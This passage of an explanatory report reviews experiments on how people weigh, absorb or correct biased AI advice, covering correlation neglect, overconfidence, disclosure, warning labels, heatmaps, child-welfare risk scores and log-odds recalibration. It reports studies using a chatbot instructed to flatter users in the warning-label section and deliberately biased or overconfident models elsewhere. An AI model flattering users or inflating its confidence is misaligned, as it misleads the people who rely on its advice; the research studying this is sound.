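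Advice labeled as coming from AI changed 34% to 54.5% of answers, with the lowest rate on sarcasm and the highest on cities. The label affected how often people used the advice, and they used it more when they expected its source to be good at the task. Among those who changed their answer, the label made no detectable difference to how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe two stages, in which people decide whether to use the advice and then how far to follow it. The researchers found a similar pattern when 37 dermatologists judged whether to biopsy a patch of skin. Those who got advice from a real AI model changed 30% of their answers.

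People changed their answers more often when they were less sure of them and when the advice was stated confidently. An overconfident model may therefore influence people more than a cautious model that is equally accurate.

The split into two stages matters because the same average weight can do different amounts of damage. In the earlier protection example, a 10-point underestimate of every risk cost 0.25 per decision. Suppose people whose own estimates are correct receive this biased advice:

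| How people use the advice | Average weight | Error in the final estimate | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 40% of the way | 0.4 | 4 points in every case | 0.04 |
| Four in five move halfway | 0.4 | 5 points in 80% of cases | 0.05 |
| Two in five adopt it completely | 0.4 | 10 points in 40% of cases | 0.10 |

The loss grows with the square of the error, so it is largest when a few people absorb the whole bias.

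A larger experiment found an even sharper split between estimates that didn't move and estimates that moved a lot. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (short for data-generating process), showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person in the photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They got no feedback. They left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged, although the AI was right 76% of the time and their own first estimates pointed to the right answer only 62% of the time. Estimates moved towards the AI's answer by an average of 7 percentage points, so those that changed must have moved by an average of about 33 points.

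People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly certain of. Among participants who gave at most a 10% chance of "over 21", the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI disagreed. When the AI contradicted a milder opinion, participants moved by only about 8 points.

The AI gave no number, so Kovach and colleagues could not calculate a weight directly. Instead, they fitted a version of the formula that also estimates the number people moved towards. On average, people moved 30% of the way to 85% after "over 21", and 23% of the way to 14% after "under 21". The formula describes the averages well, but it wrongly implies that nearly everybody moves a little each time.

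### Measured weights for company and personal AI

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how much weight people give advice when it comes from more than one source. In their online game, 69 participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a company AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then made a final forecast.

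| Source of the advice | One weight fitted to all forecasts | Average of each person's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The fitted weights are higher than the averages because they depend more on forecasts where the advice was far from the person's own estimate. This suggests people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice in those cases. A tilt of 10 units would shift the final forecasts by 5.5 to 6.5 units according to the fitted weights for AI advice, but by about 4 according to the averages. The differences between the sources are too uncertain to interpret. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the company AI's fitted weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79.

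When participants saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the company AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. If only the company AI were biased by 10 units, the final forecast would shift by 3.7 units. If both AIs had that same bias, it would shift by 6.5 units, as much as if participants had seen only the company AI. As with averages of several models, adding a second AI recommendation dilutes a bias only if the second AI doesn't share that bias.

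These weights may not apply to people who get no feedback, because Liu and Sinchaisri revealed the outcome after each of these forecasts. They also set the recommendations in advance instead of getting them from a live AI.

Some bias never reaches a decision because people don't open the tool. In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never got it in any round that required a code. An estimate that appears automatically on a manager's form will reach far more decisions than one in a separate program.

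### The same weight for a strong and a weak model

People should give more weight to better advice, but they may not be able to tell which advice is better. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI. Each person worked with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The paper found almost no difference in how people used the two models.

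| Share of answers correct | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |

Participants gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. This weight applies to log-odds, not percentages, so strong evidence can still change someone's mind. Suppose the AI's answer has a 98% chance of being right, which is a log-odds of 3.9. Multiplying by 0.285 reduces this to 1.1. A person who is 60% sure of a different answer has a log-odds of −0.4 for the AI's answer, so the total is 0.7, or 67% in favour of the AI. This helps explain how participants followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements despite the low weight.

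Participants should have followed GPT-4o more often. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, a similar rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. Kong and colleagues think the participants did better because they could read and judge the model's reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

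If people give every model a similar weight, they absorb a similar share of each model's bias, however good its estimates are. ChatBench supports this only indirectly, because it compared two models that differed in accuracy and did not give them different known biases. The weight also varies with circumstances such as the person's own confidence, but it seems to change little with the quality of the source. In the experiment with photographs, telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was hardly changed how they revised their estimates.

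### A biased assistant that improved forecasts

An older experiment might suggest that people can filter out a model's bias. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people a chat assistant and asked them to forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day. One group got GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group got the same model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group got a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

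When the researchers put the six questions directly to the biased assistant, all its answers were too high, by between 13% and 471%. Yet the people who used it made smaller errors than the control group:

| Error (lower is better) | Control | Superforecaster assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
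| Median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation and have no sign, so they show how far forecasts were from the truth but not whether they tended to be too high. People can absorb much of a bias and still become more accurate if they started far enough from the truth. Suppose the right answer is 100, a person first guesses 40 and the assistant suggests 150. If the person gives the advice a weight of 0.4, the final forecast is 84. With advice of exactly 100, it would have been 64. The biased advice gave the better result because its error was in the opposite direction to the person's own.

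Something like this probably happened on the question about the Bitcoin network's computing power. Many people in the other two groups gave answers that were far too low, and some may have confused the figure with Bitcoin's price. The median forecast in the biased assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher and much closer to the truth.

When that question is excluded, users of the biased assistant still had a lower average error than the control group, but their median error was nearly twice as high. A few wild guesses can dominate an average but have little effect on a median. The biased assistant may therefore have helped mainly by preventing wild guesses while making the typical forecast worse, as we would expect if people absorbed part of its bias. This comparison is only suggestive because Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to exclude the question.

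The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so the experiment shows that a strong model that gives biased forecasts can be more useful than a weak model that gives none. To measure how much bias people absorb, researchers would have to record each person's forecast before and after the advice and compare advice that differs only in its bias.

### Counting the same evidence twice

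The weight on advice assumes that people settle between their own estimate and the model's. But their final estimate can be more extreme than both if they treat the advice as new evidence when it rests on evidence they already have. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. Their example is a physician who counts key test results twice because they don't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes those results into account.

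Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. A radiologist then notices a shadow on the X-ray that is three times as common with pneumonia as without it, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. An AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 75%. If the AI used no other evidence, the right answer is still 75%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent will multiply the odds by three again and get 9 to 1, or 90%. If the radiologist did the same with a second AI that relied on the same shadow, the odds would reach 27 to 1, or 96%.

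Evidence against pneumonia would have the opposite effect and turn a correct 25% into 10%. Correlation neglect therefore pushes estimates away from 50% in either direction, but it can also magnify a bias that the person and the model share. If a manager and a model both base their estimates on the same flattering proposal, both may estimate a 70% chance of success when 60% is right. A manager who started from even odds and treats the two estimates as independent will multiply odds of 7/3 by 7/3 and get 5.4 to 1, or 84%, which increases the error from 10 points to 24.

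The best-known evidence of correlation neglect with AI advice comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for conditions such as pneumonia. According to Kovach and colleagues' summary, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and overlooked the connection between those predictions and their own readings.

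These two mistakes partly offset each other. If the radiologist in the example gives the AI's evidence half weight, the odds rise by a factor of √3 instead of 3, giving a probability of 84%, which is still too high but better than 90%. Kong and colleagues calculate that a person who ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight can become less accurate if the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. When the overlap is 90%, the AI's advice helps only if the AI has at least 80% as much evidence as the person, or 60% if the person gives it half weight. Encouraging people to trust an AI more could therefore make their decisions worse.

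To compare their results with those for the radiologists, Kovach and colleagues fitted the kind of statistical model that Agarwal and colleagues had used. They too found that people gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own opinion (0.51 against 0.78, where 1 is full weight). But the model captured only 42% of the predictable variation in people's final estimates, while simpler rules captured more than 90%. Under the model, people who are nearly certain should barely move, but they moved furthest when the AI contradicted them. Kovach and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in the radiologists' data. The AI in their own study gave a verdict, while the radiologists' AI gave a probability, so the two groups may still have reasoned differently.

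Outside radiology, the evidence for double counting is weaker. In the experiment with photographs, participants who already put the chance of "over 21" above 62% hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them. If they had treated its answer as new evidence, they should have become more certain. In the ChatBench data, Kong and colleagues rejected the idea that people completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. They could not measure how well people allow for this overlap because it was so small. They estimated that people already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's.

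### More confidence than accuracy

AI advice can also make people too sure of their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. Without AI, people got 66% of the questions right but thought they had got 70% right. In a second experiment, participants answered, saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their answer and their confidence. Some also saw how confident the model was.

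Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence by more. Confidence rose by about 10 points among people who saw only the answer and by about 14 among those who also saw the model's confidence, so overconfidence grew by 4.2 and 7.6 points respectively.

Most of the change came from people who had been unsure:

| Change among people with below-median confidence | Saw the answer only | Saw the answer and the model's confidence |
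|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +8.6 points | +11.9 points |
| Overconfidence | +7.0 points | +14.1 points |

People with above-median confidence hardly changed. When the model gave a confidence between 80% and 90%, its advice did not improve accuracy, but people still became more overconfident.

Across all participants, showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy but clearly increased overconfidence. This result complicates the case for passing the number along at every hand-off, because an inflated number misleads readers before any outcomes are known.

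The extra accuracy helps people who only have to choose an answer. But Sun and colleagues show that when people invest more the surer they are, they can lose more by overinvesting than they gain by being right more often.

People with access to AI also become less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI advice suspended judgement 36% of the time in one comparison and 44% in another, while those who could ask an AI almost never suspended judgement. Reported confidence averaged 29.6 without advice and nearly twice that with access to it. Confidence also rose when money depended on being right, though by less. *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* (Priyadarshini, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that wrong advice made people less accurate but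 far more confident.

A manager who is unsure might delay a project until better evidence arrives. A biased estimate that removes this doubt can therefore do harm even if it barely changes the manager's own estimate. The manager's new confidence might also make the bias harder to correct, since Vodrahalli and colleagues found that confident people were less likely to change their answers after advice. But their participants were confident before they saw any advice, and confidence that comes from an AI may be easier to weaken.

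## Whether people correct for a bias they could know about

Someone who knows that a model's estimates are 10 points too high could remove the bias by subtracting 10 points from each. In experiments, people who learn that an AI is biased often trust it less instead of correcting its estimates, which can leave the bias in place or make their final estimates worse.

Suppose a manager with a 60% threshold normally gives the model's estimates a weight of 0.4. The manager then learns that the estimates are 10 points too high, and has two projects to decide on:

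| | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate | 55% | 65% |
| Model's estimate | 75% | 60% |
| Final estimate if the manager ignores the bias | 63% | 63% |
| Final estimate if the manager halves the weight | 59% | 64% |
| Final estimate if the manager subtracts 10 points first | 59% | 59% |

Both responses work on the first project. On the second, the model's estimate of success is lower than the manager's, even with its optimistic bias. Halving the weight on the model's estimate therefore raises the final estimate, and the manager funds a project they would have rejected using the corrected figure. People who distrust a model move back towards their own estimate, whether it is higher or lower than the model's, and they lose some of the information in the model's estimate.

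To correct for a bias, people need to know its direction and roughly its size. If a model's estimates are 10 points too high, subtracting less than 20 points reduces the error, but subtracting 20 makes them 10 points too low. People can distrust a model without knowing the direction or size of its bias, which may be why distrust is so common.

### Learning from feedback

People can learn to adjust for an AI's overconfidence if they find out straight away whether each of its answers was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people completed 50 trials each. Each time, they watched coloured dots move for a second, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence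 was the only useful clue.

Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI. All four were right half of the time, but their confidence meant different things:

| Version of the AI | Best rule for believing it | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
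| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

The group with the overconfident AI learned to reject most of its wrong answers while still accepting most of its right ones. At first, these participants believed 62% of the wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they believed only 19% of the wrong answers but 92% of the right ones. If they had simply become more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more of the right answers too.

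Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is a person's baseline trust in the AI and *w* is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, the person adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the result was. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. These averages imply that participants at first believed the AI when its confidence was above about 25%, and by the end only when it was above about 66%. The best threshold was 75%, so they made most of the needed correction.

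People learned the most when they were confident that the AI was right and it turned out to be wrong. In the fitted model, someone who is 90% sure that the overconfident AI is right and then sees it fail lowers *b* by about 0.41. After that one failure, they expect an answer the AI gives with 50% confidence to be right 55% of the time, down from 65%.

The reversed scale was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. People seem able to shift a scale up or down, but many cannot reverse it. Correcting for an ordinary bias, such as a model being too optimistic, only requires a shift, so this failure matters less there.

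The task strongly favoured learning. Participants saw 50 outcomes in roughly nine minutes, whereas a company may wait years for as many. The AI's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, while the coding agents' estimates of their own success separated successes from failures much less well. Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing.

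A more realistic experiment also found that people adapt, though less completely. In pilot sessions for *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations* (Luong, Kumar and Lang, 2021), 63 business students reviewed 100 real past loan applications in ten rounds of ten. Half of the loans had turned out badly. For each loan, the students made a first decision, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. After every round they learned how the loans had performed and how often they and the AI had been right.

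The researchers split the applicants at random into a Purple and an Orange group. Some students got an AI that was biased against Purple applicants:

| Error by the biased AI | Purple | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans it rejected | 60% | 20% |
| Bad loans it approved | 20% | 60% |

The other students got an AI with a rate of 20% in all four cells.

Over the ten rounds, the biased AI widened the gap between the groups in students' final decisions by 8 points for rejected good loans and 10.4 points for approved bad ones. The AI's own gaps were 40 points, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of its bias carried over into the students' decisions. In the last five rounds, students with the biased AI made the imaginary bank $4,546 more per round than that AI would have made alone. Students with the unbiased AI made $2,395 less per round than their AI would have made alone.

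That comparison makes the first group look somewhat better than it should, because the biased AI was also less accurate (60% against 80%) and therefore easier to outperform. It is also unclear whether these students corrected the bias or just relied on the AI less. They trusted it 15% less than the other students trusted theirs, but rated its fairness about the same, at 4.8 against 5.1 out of 7. They seem to have noticed that the advice was poor, but not which people it disadvantaged.

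Knowing the pattern would have helped the students. When the biased AI approved a loan, the loan was good 67% of the time for Purple applicants and 57% of the time for Orange applicants. Its rejections were more reliable for Orange applicants. A student who understood the bias would have trusted Purple approvals and Orange rejections more than the AI's other predictions, instead of trusting all of them less.

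### Disclosing the bias

Many users never see outcomes, but someone could still tell them about a bias. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was a script with prepared answers. It was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

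In the first experiment, 126 people got no help in judging the AI's confidence. In the second, another 126 read a statement that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also got feedback on each of ten practice tasks and then learned the AI's overall accuracy. Everyone then did 30 more tasks without feedback.

| | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, with help | Calibrated AI, with help |
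|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% | – |
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 70% | 46% | 59% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 12.5 points |

With the help, most people knew that the AI was overconfident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. If they had subtracted 10 points from its confidence, they would have been in about the same position as the group with the calibrated AI, and should have adopted its advice about 59% of the time, but they adopted it only 46% of the time. They followed less wrong advice than the people without help, but they also rejected more right advice.

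The results for the underconfident AI are even clearer evidence that people were not correcting for the bias. With help, 76% of participants recognised that this AI was better than it claimed, so they should have relied on it more. The group with help had an adoption rate of 45%, compared with 40% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. They also trusted the accuracy of its predictions less on average, at 4.4 compared with 5.0.

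The statement's wording may have contributed, because it illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who applied the example literally would have turned estimates that were 10 points too high into estimates that were 10 points too low. Participants could have worked out the real gap from the practice tasks, but only from ten answers. They received the statement and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

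#### Disclosing accuracy

Disclosure works better when the right response is to trust the AI less. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw GPT-4's choice and could switch to it. The researchers selected the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of them, and told half of the participants the percentage.

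| GPT-4's accuracy | Switched to its choice, not told | Switched to its choice, told | Change in accuracy, not told | Change in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

People who were not told the AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60% and relied on all three versions to a similar extent. Telling people the accuracy corrected that expectation and prevented the loss from the worst AI, which did worse than random guessing among three contestants. Luong and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2019 experiment by Lauren Rhue, in which people who guessed ages and rated beauty with a biased AI's help made fewer errors when they knew its error rate.

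An accuracy figure is enough to decide how much weight to give advice, but it doesn't show the direction of any bias. A manager who learned that a model's forecasts are "60% accurate" would still not know whether to raise or lower them.

#### Warning labels

A warning can also give the direction of a bias but not its size. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat with one of three messages: that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this harms relationships and well-being.

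The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything. The other two changed people's opinion of the chatbot a little. The table gives the differences from the group without a label, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
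| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them. Their results support a slightly weaker claim. The point estimates for believing oneself in the right are nearly as large as those for objectivity, and their 95% confidence intervals extend to −0.19 and −0.20. Before the study, the researchers decided to count a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more, and these two results don't meet that standard. For the strongest label, the result for repairing the conflict does meet it, since the largest improvement in the interval is 0.09. The labels may therefore have had a small effect on people's judgement, but a large one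 is unlikely.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a flattering model may still influence people who distrust it because they feel understood, and the labels did not reduce that feeling. The warnings also left users to guess which replies were flattery and how far to discount them. To correct for the flattery, a person who had just been told eight times that their behaviour was reasonable would have had to estimate how sure of it they would have been otherwise.

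The chatbot gave no probabilities, so the result does not transfer directly to a forecast of 70%, which a user could at least lower by some amount. But it is a reason to doubt that a general notice such as "this model may be optimistic" would remove much of a bias. People can react to a warning without correcting for the bias, which was also the problem with warning GPT-5.4 about its own optimism.

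### Explanations

People might notice a model's bias if they could see why it arrived at an estimate. A 2023 trial in the medical journal *JAMA* tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The researchers, led by Sarah Jabbour, deliberately trained some of the AI models in the trial to be biased, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

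Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
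| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps might help somewhat but almost certainly don't recover all 11.

To correct for the bias using the heatmap, a clinician would first have had to notice that the marked area had nothing to do with the lungs. The clinician would then have had to work out that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, that it therefore overestimated the probability of pneumonia in old patients, and by how much. Jabbour makes the related point that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A message such as "this model overestimates pneumonia by 20 points in patients over 80" would have made these steps unnecessary, but the trial did not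 test one.

Explanations often add little even when the AI is good. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

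### Paying people to look for bias

People may also fail to correct a bias because they have little reason to look for it. In two experiments reported in *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Li and Fan offered people rewards for identifying and correcting biased predictions. In the first, the reward reduced bias compared with a control group and left accuracy unchanged. In the second, the reward's advantage over a reward for accuracy was greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

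The second comparison matters for companies, since most already reward good results in some form. A manager with a bonus for successful projects has a reason to want accurate estimates, but may still never ask whether the model is biased. However, offering a reward for finding bias also suggests that there is bias to find, so part of the effect may come from this hint rather than the money.

### Harsh and lenient errors

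Whether people correct an AI's error can depend on its direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five parts were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, which made the suggestion too harsh because the fair grade was 8, while the rest saw one with a single correct part, for which the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and half that an algorithm had.

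The teachers then gave their own grades. If they had all kept the 5, the average distance from the fair grade would have been 3 points.

| Suggested grade | Distance left, colleague's grade | Distance left, algorithm's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, a harsh grade left a distance that was 0.30 points (22%) larger when it supposedly came from an algorithm. For lenient grades, the supposed source made no significant difference.

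Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as competent. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both the harsh and the lenient case, and they gave these ratings after choosing their grades. The effect appeared mainly among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

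Teachers left a larger error after lenient suggested grades than after harsh ones, whether the suggestions came from an AI or another source, perhaps because lowering a student's grade is less pleasant than raising it. They could find the right grade by counting the correct parts, yet they reduced the average distance from it by only 36% to 54%. Managers have no such checklist for a project's chance of success, so they would probably correct a biased probability even less.

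### Overrides in practice

The best field evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the family. For a time, the software fetched some of those records incorrectly, often as zeros, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

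The workers did use the tool. After its introduction, the share of cases with the highest recalculated risk that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not rely on the displayed score alone. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with around 30% of the other cases with scores in that range. The outcomes supported these choices, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

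Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They treated overestimated cases about the same as correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale. There, the software flagged cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The workers could have done all of this without noticing the fault. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so a dangerous case would have worried them even when its score was low. Anyone who combines such an impression with the score will investigate underestimated cases more often than others with the same score. The study is therefore good evidence that independent information limits how much a score's errors affect people's decisions, but weaker evidence that people detect a bias and adjust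 for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and that people trained with the score from the start might behave differently.

A manager who knows a project only from the proposal that the model also read has no separate source of information like the phone call, and may well make the same error as the model.

Judges often override risk tools, but this doesn't necessarily correct the tools' errors. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review of earlier research, tools meant to reduce pretrial detention had little or no effect, largely because judges differed widely in how closely they followed them. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

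Research in Maryland examined sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. The Greek teachers similarly removed more of the harsh errors than the lenient ones. Both patterns favoured leniency, so people may correct errors mainly when doing so gives them the result they already wanted. If so, a manager who hopes to fund a project would tend to leave an optimistic estimate alone.

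### When people corrected the error

People came closest to a true correction in the dot experiment, where they saw the outcome of every answer within seconds and the AI's confidence meant the same thing throughout. The call workers got no feedback on the fault, but they limited the damage from wrong scores because they had separate and better information. Disclosure prevented harm in the lie-detection experiment, where the best response to a poor adviser was to ignore it. Knowing the direction of the error was not enough for the people who named cities to correct for it, and heatmaps were not enough for the clinicians.

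Working conditions probably matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice, while being held accountable for their decisions made them rely on it less.

None of these experiments tested whether people correct for a bias in a language model's probabilities after being told its direction and size. Participants in the city experiment were told the direction of the error, but the AI was scripted and the error was in its confidence in its own answers. The warning labels were about a real language model, but it gave no probabilities.

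A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could record people's own estimates, show them a model's forecasts, and tell half of them that the forecasts average 10 points too high. If people who give the model a weight of 0.4 subtract the 10 points, their final estimates will be 4 points lower than those of people who weren't told, whether they started above or below the model. If they only trust the model less, their final estimates will be lower if they started below the model and higher if they started above it. Averaging everyone together could hide this difference, so the researchers would have to analyse people who started below the model separately from those who started above it.

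Where people can't correct for the bias, a company can change who decides. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded from their experiment with radiologists that, unless people stop making these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with the AI's help. But if the AI decides alone, its full bias carries into the decision unless somebody has corrected the estimate first.

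## Correcting the bias inside the pipeline

If people can't be relied on to correct a biased estimate, software can correct it before anyone reads or acts on it. The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed number of points, but this fails near the ends of the scale. If a model is 15 points too high at 80%, subtracting 15 points everywhere turns 10% into −5%.

### Recalibration in log-odds

The usual solution is to correct the estimates in log-odds, because any log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose events that a model rates at 80% happen 65% of the time. The log-odds of 80% are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and those of 65% are ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, so the correction is a shift of −0.77. The same shift lowers an estimate of 50% from log-odds of 0 to −0.77, which is a probability of 32%.

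| Stated | After a shift of −0.77 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 70% | 52% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |

The manager's project, rated at 70%, would fall to 52% and miss the 60% threshold.

All of these figures except the one for 80% rest on an assumption, namely that the error at 80% is the same size in log-odds everywhere else. The two invented models from the start show when that works:

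| Forecasts | Average forecast | Success rate | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, upper five | 80% | 60% | −0.98 |
| Model A, lower five | 60% | 40% | −0.81 |
| Model B, upper five | 80% | 60% | −0.98 |
| Model B, lower five | 20% | 40% | +0.98 |

A shift of −0.9 nearly fixes Model A, whose forecasts are all too high. It would make Model B's low forecasts even worse, and the best single shift for Model B is zero, which changes nothing. Platt scaling, the method that Kaddour and colleagues used on coding agents' estimates, therefore adds a second parameter:

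corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*

The shift *b* moves every forecast in the same direction. A slope *a* below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes them away from it. For Model B, a slope of 0.29 with no shift turns 80% into 60% and 20% into 40%. Software fits *a* and *b* to past outcomes.

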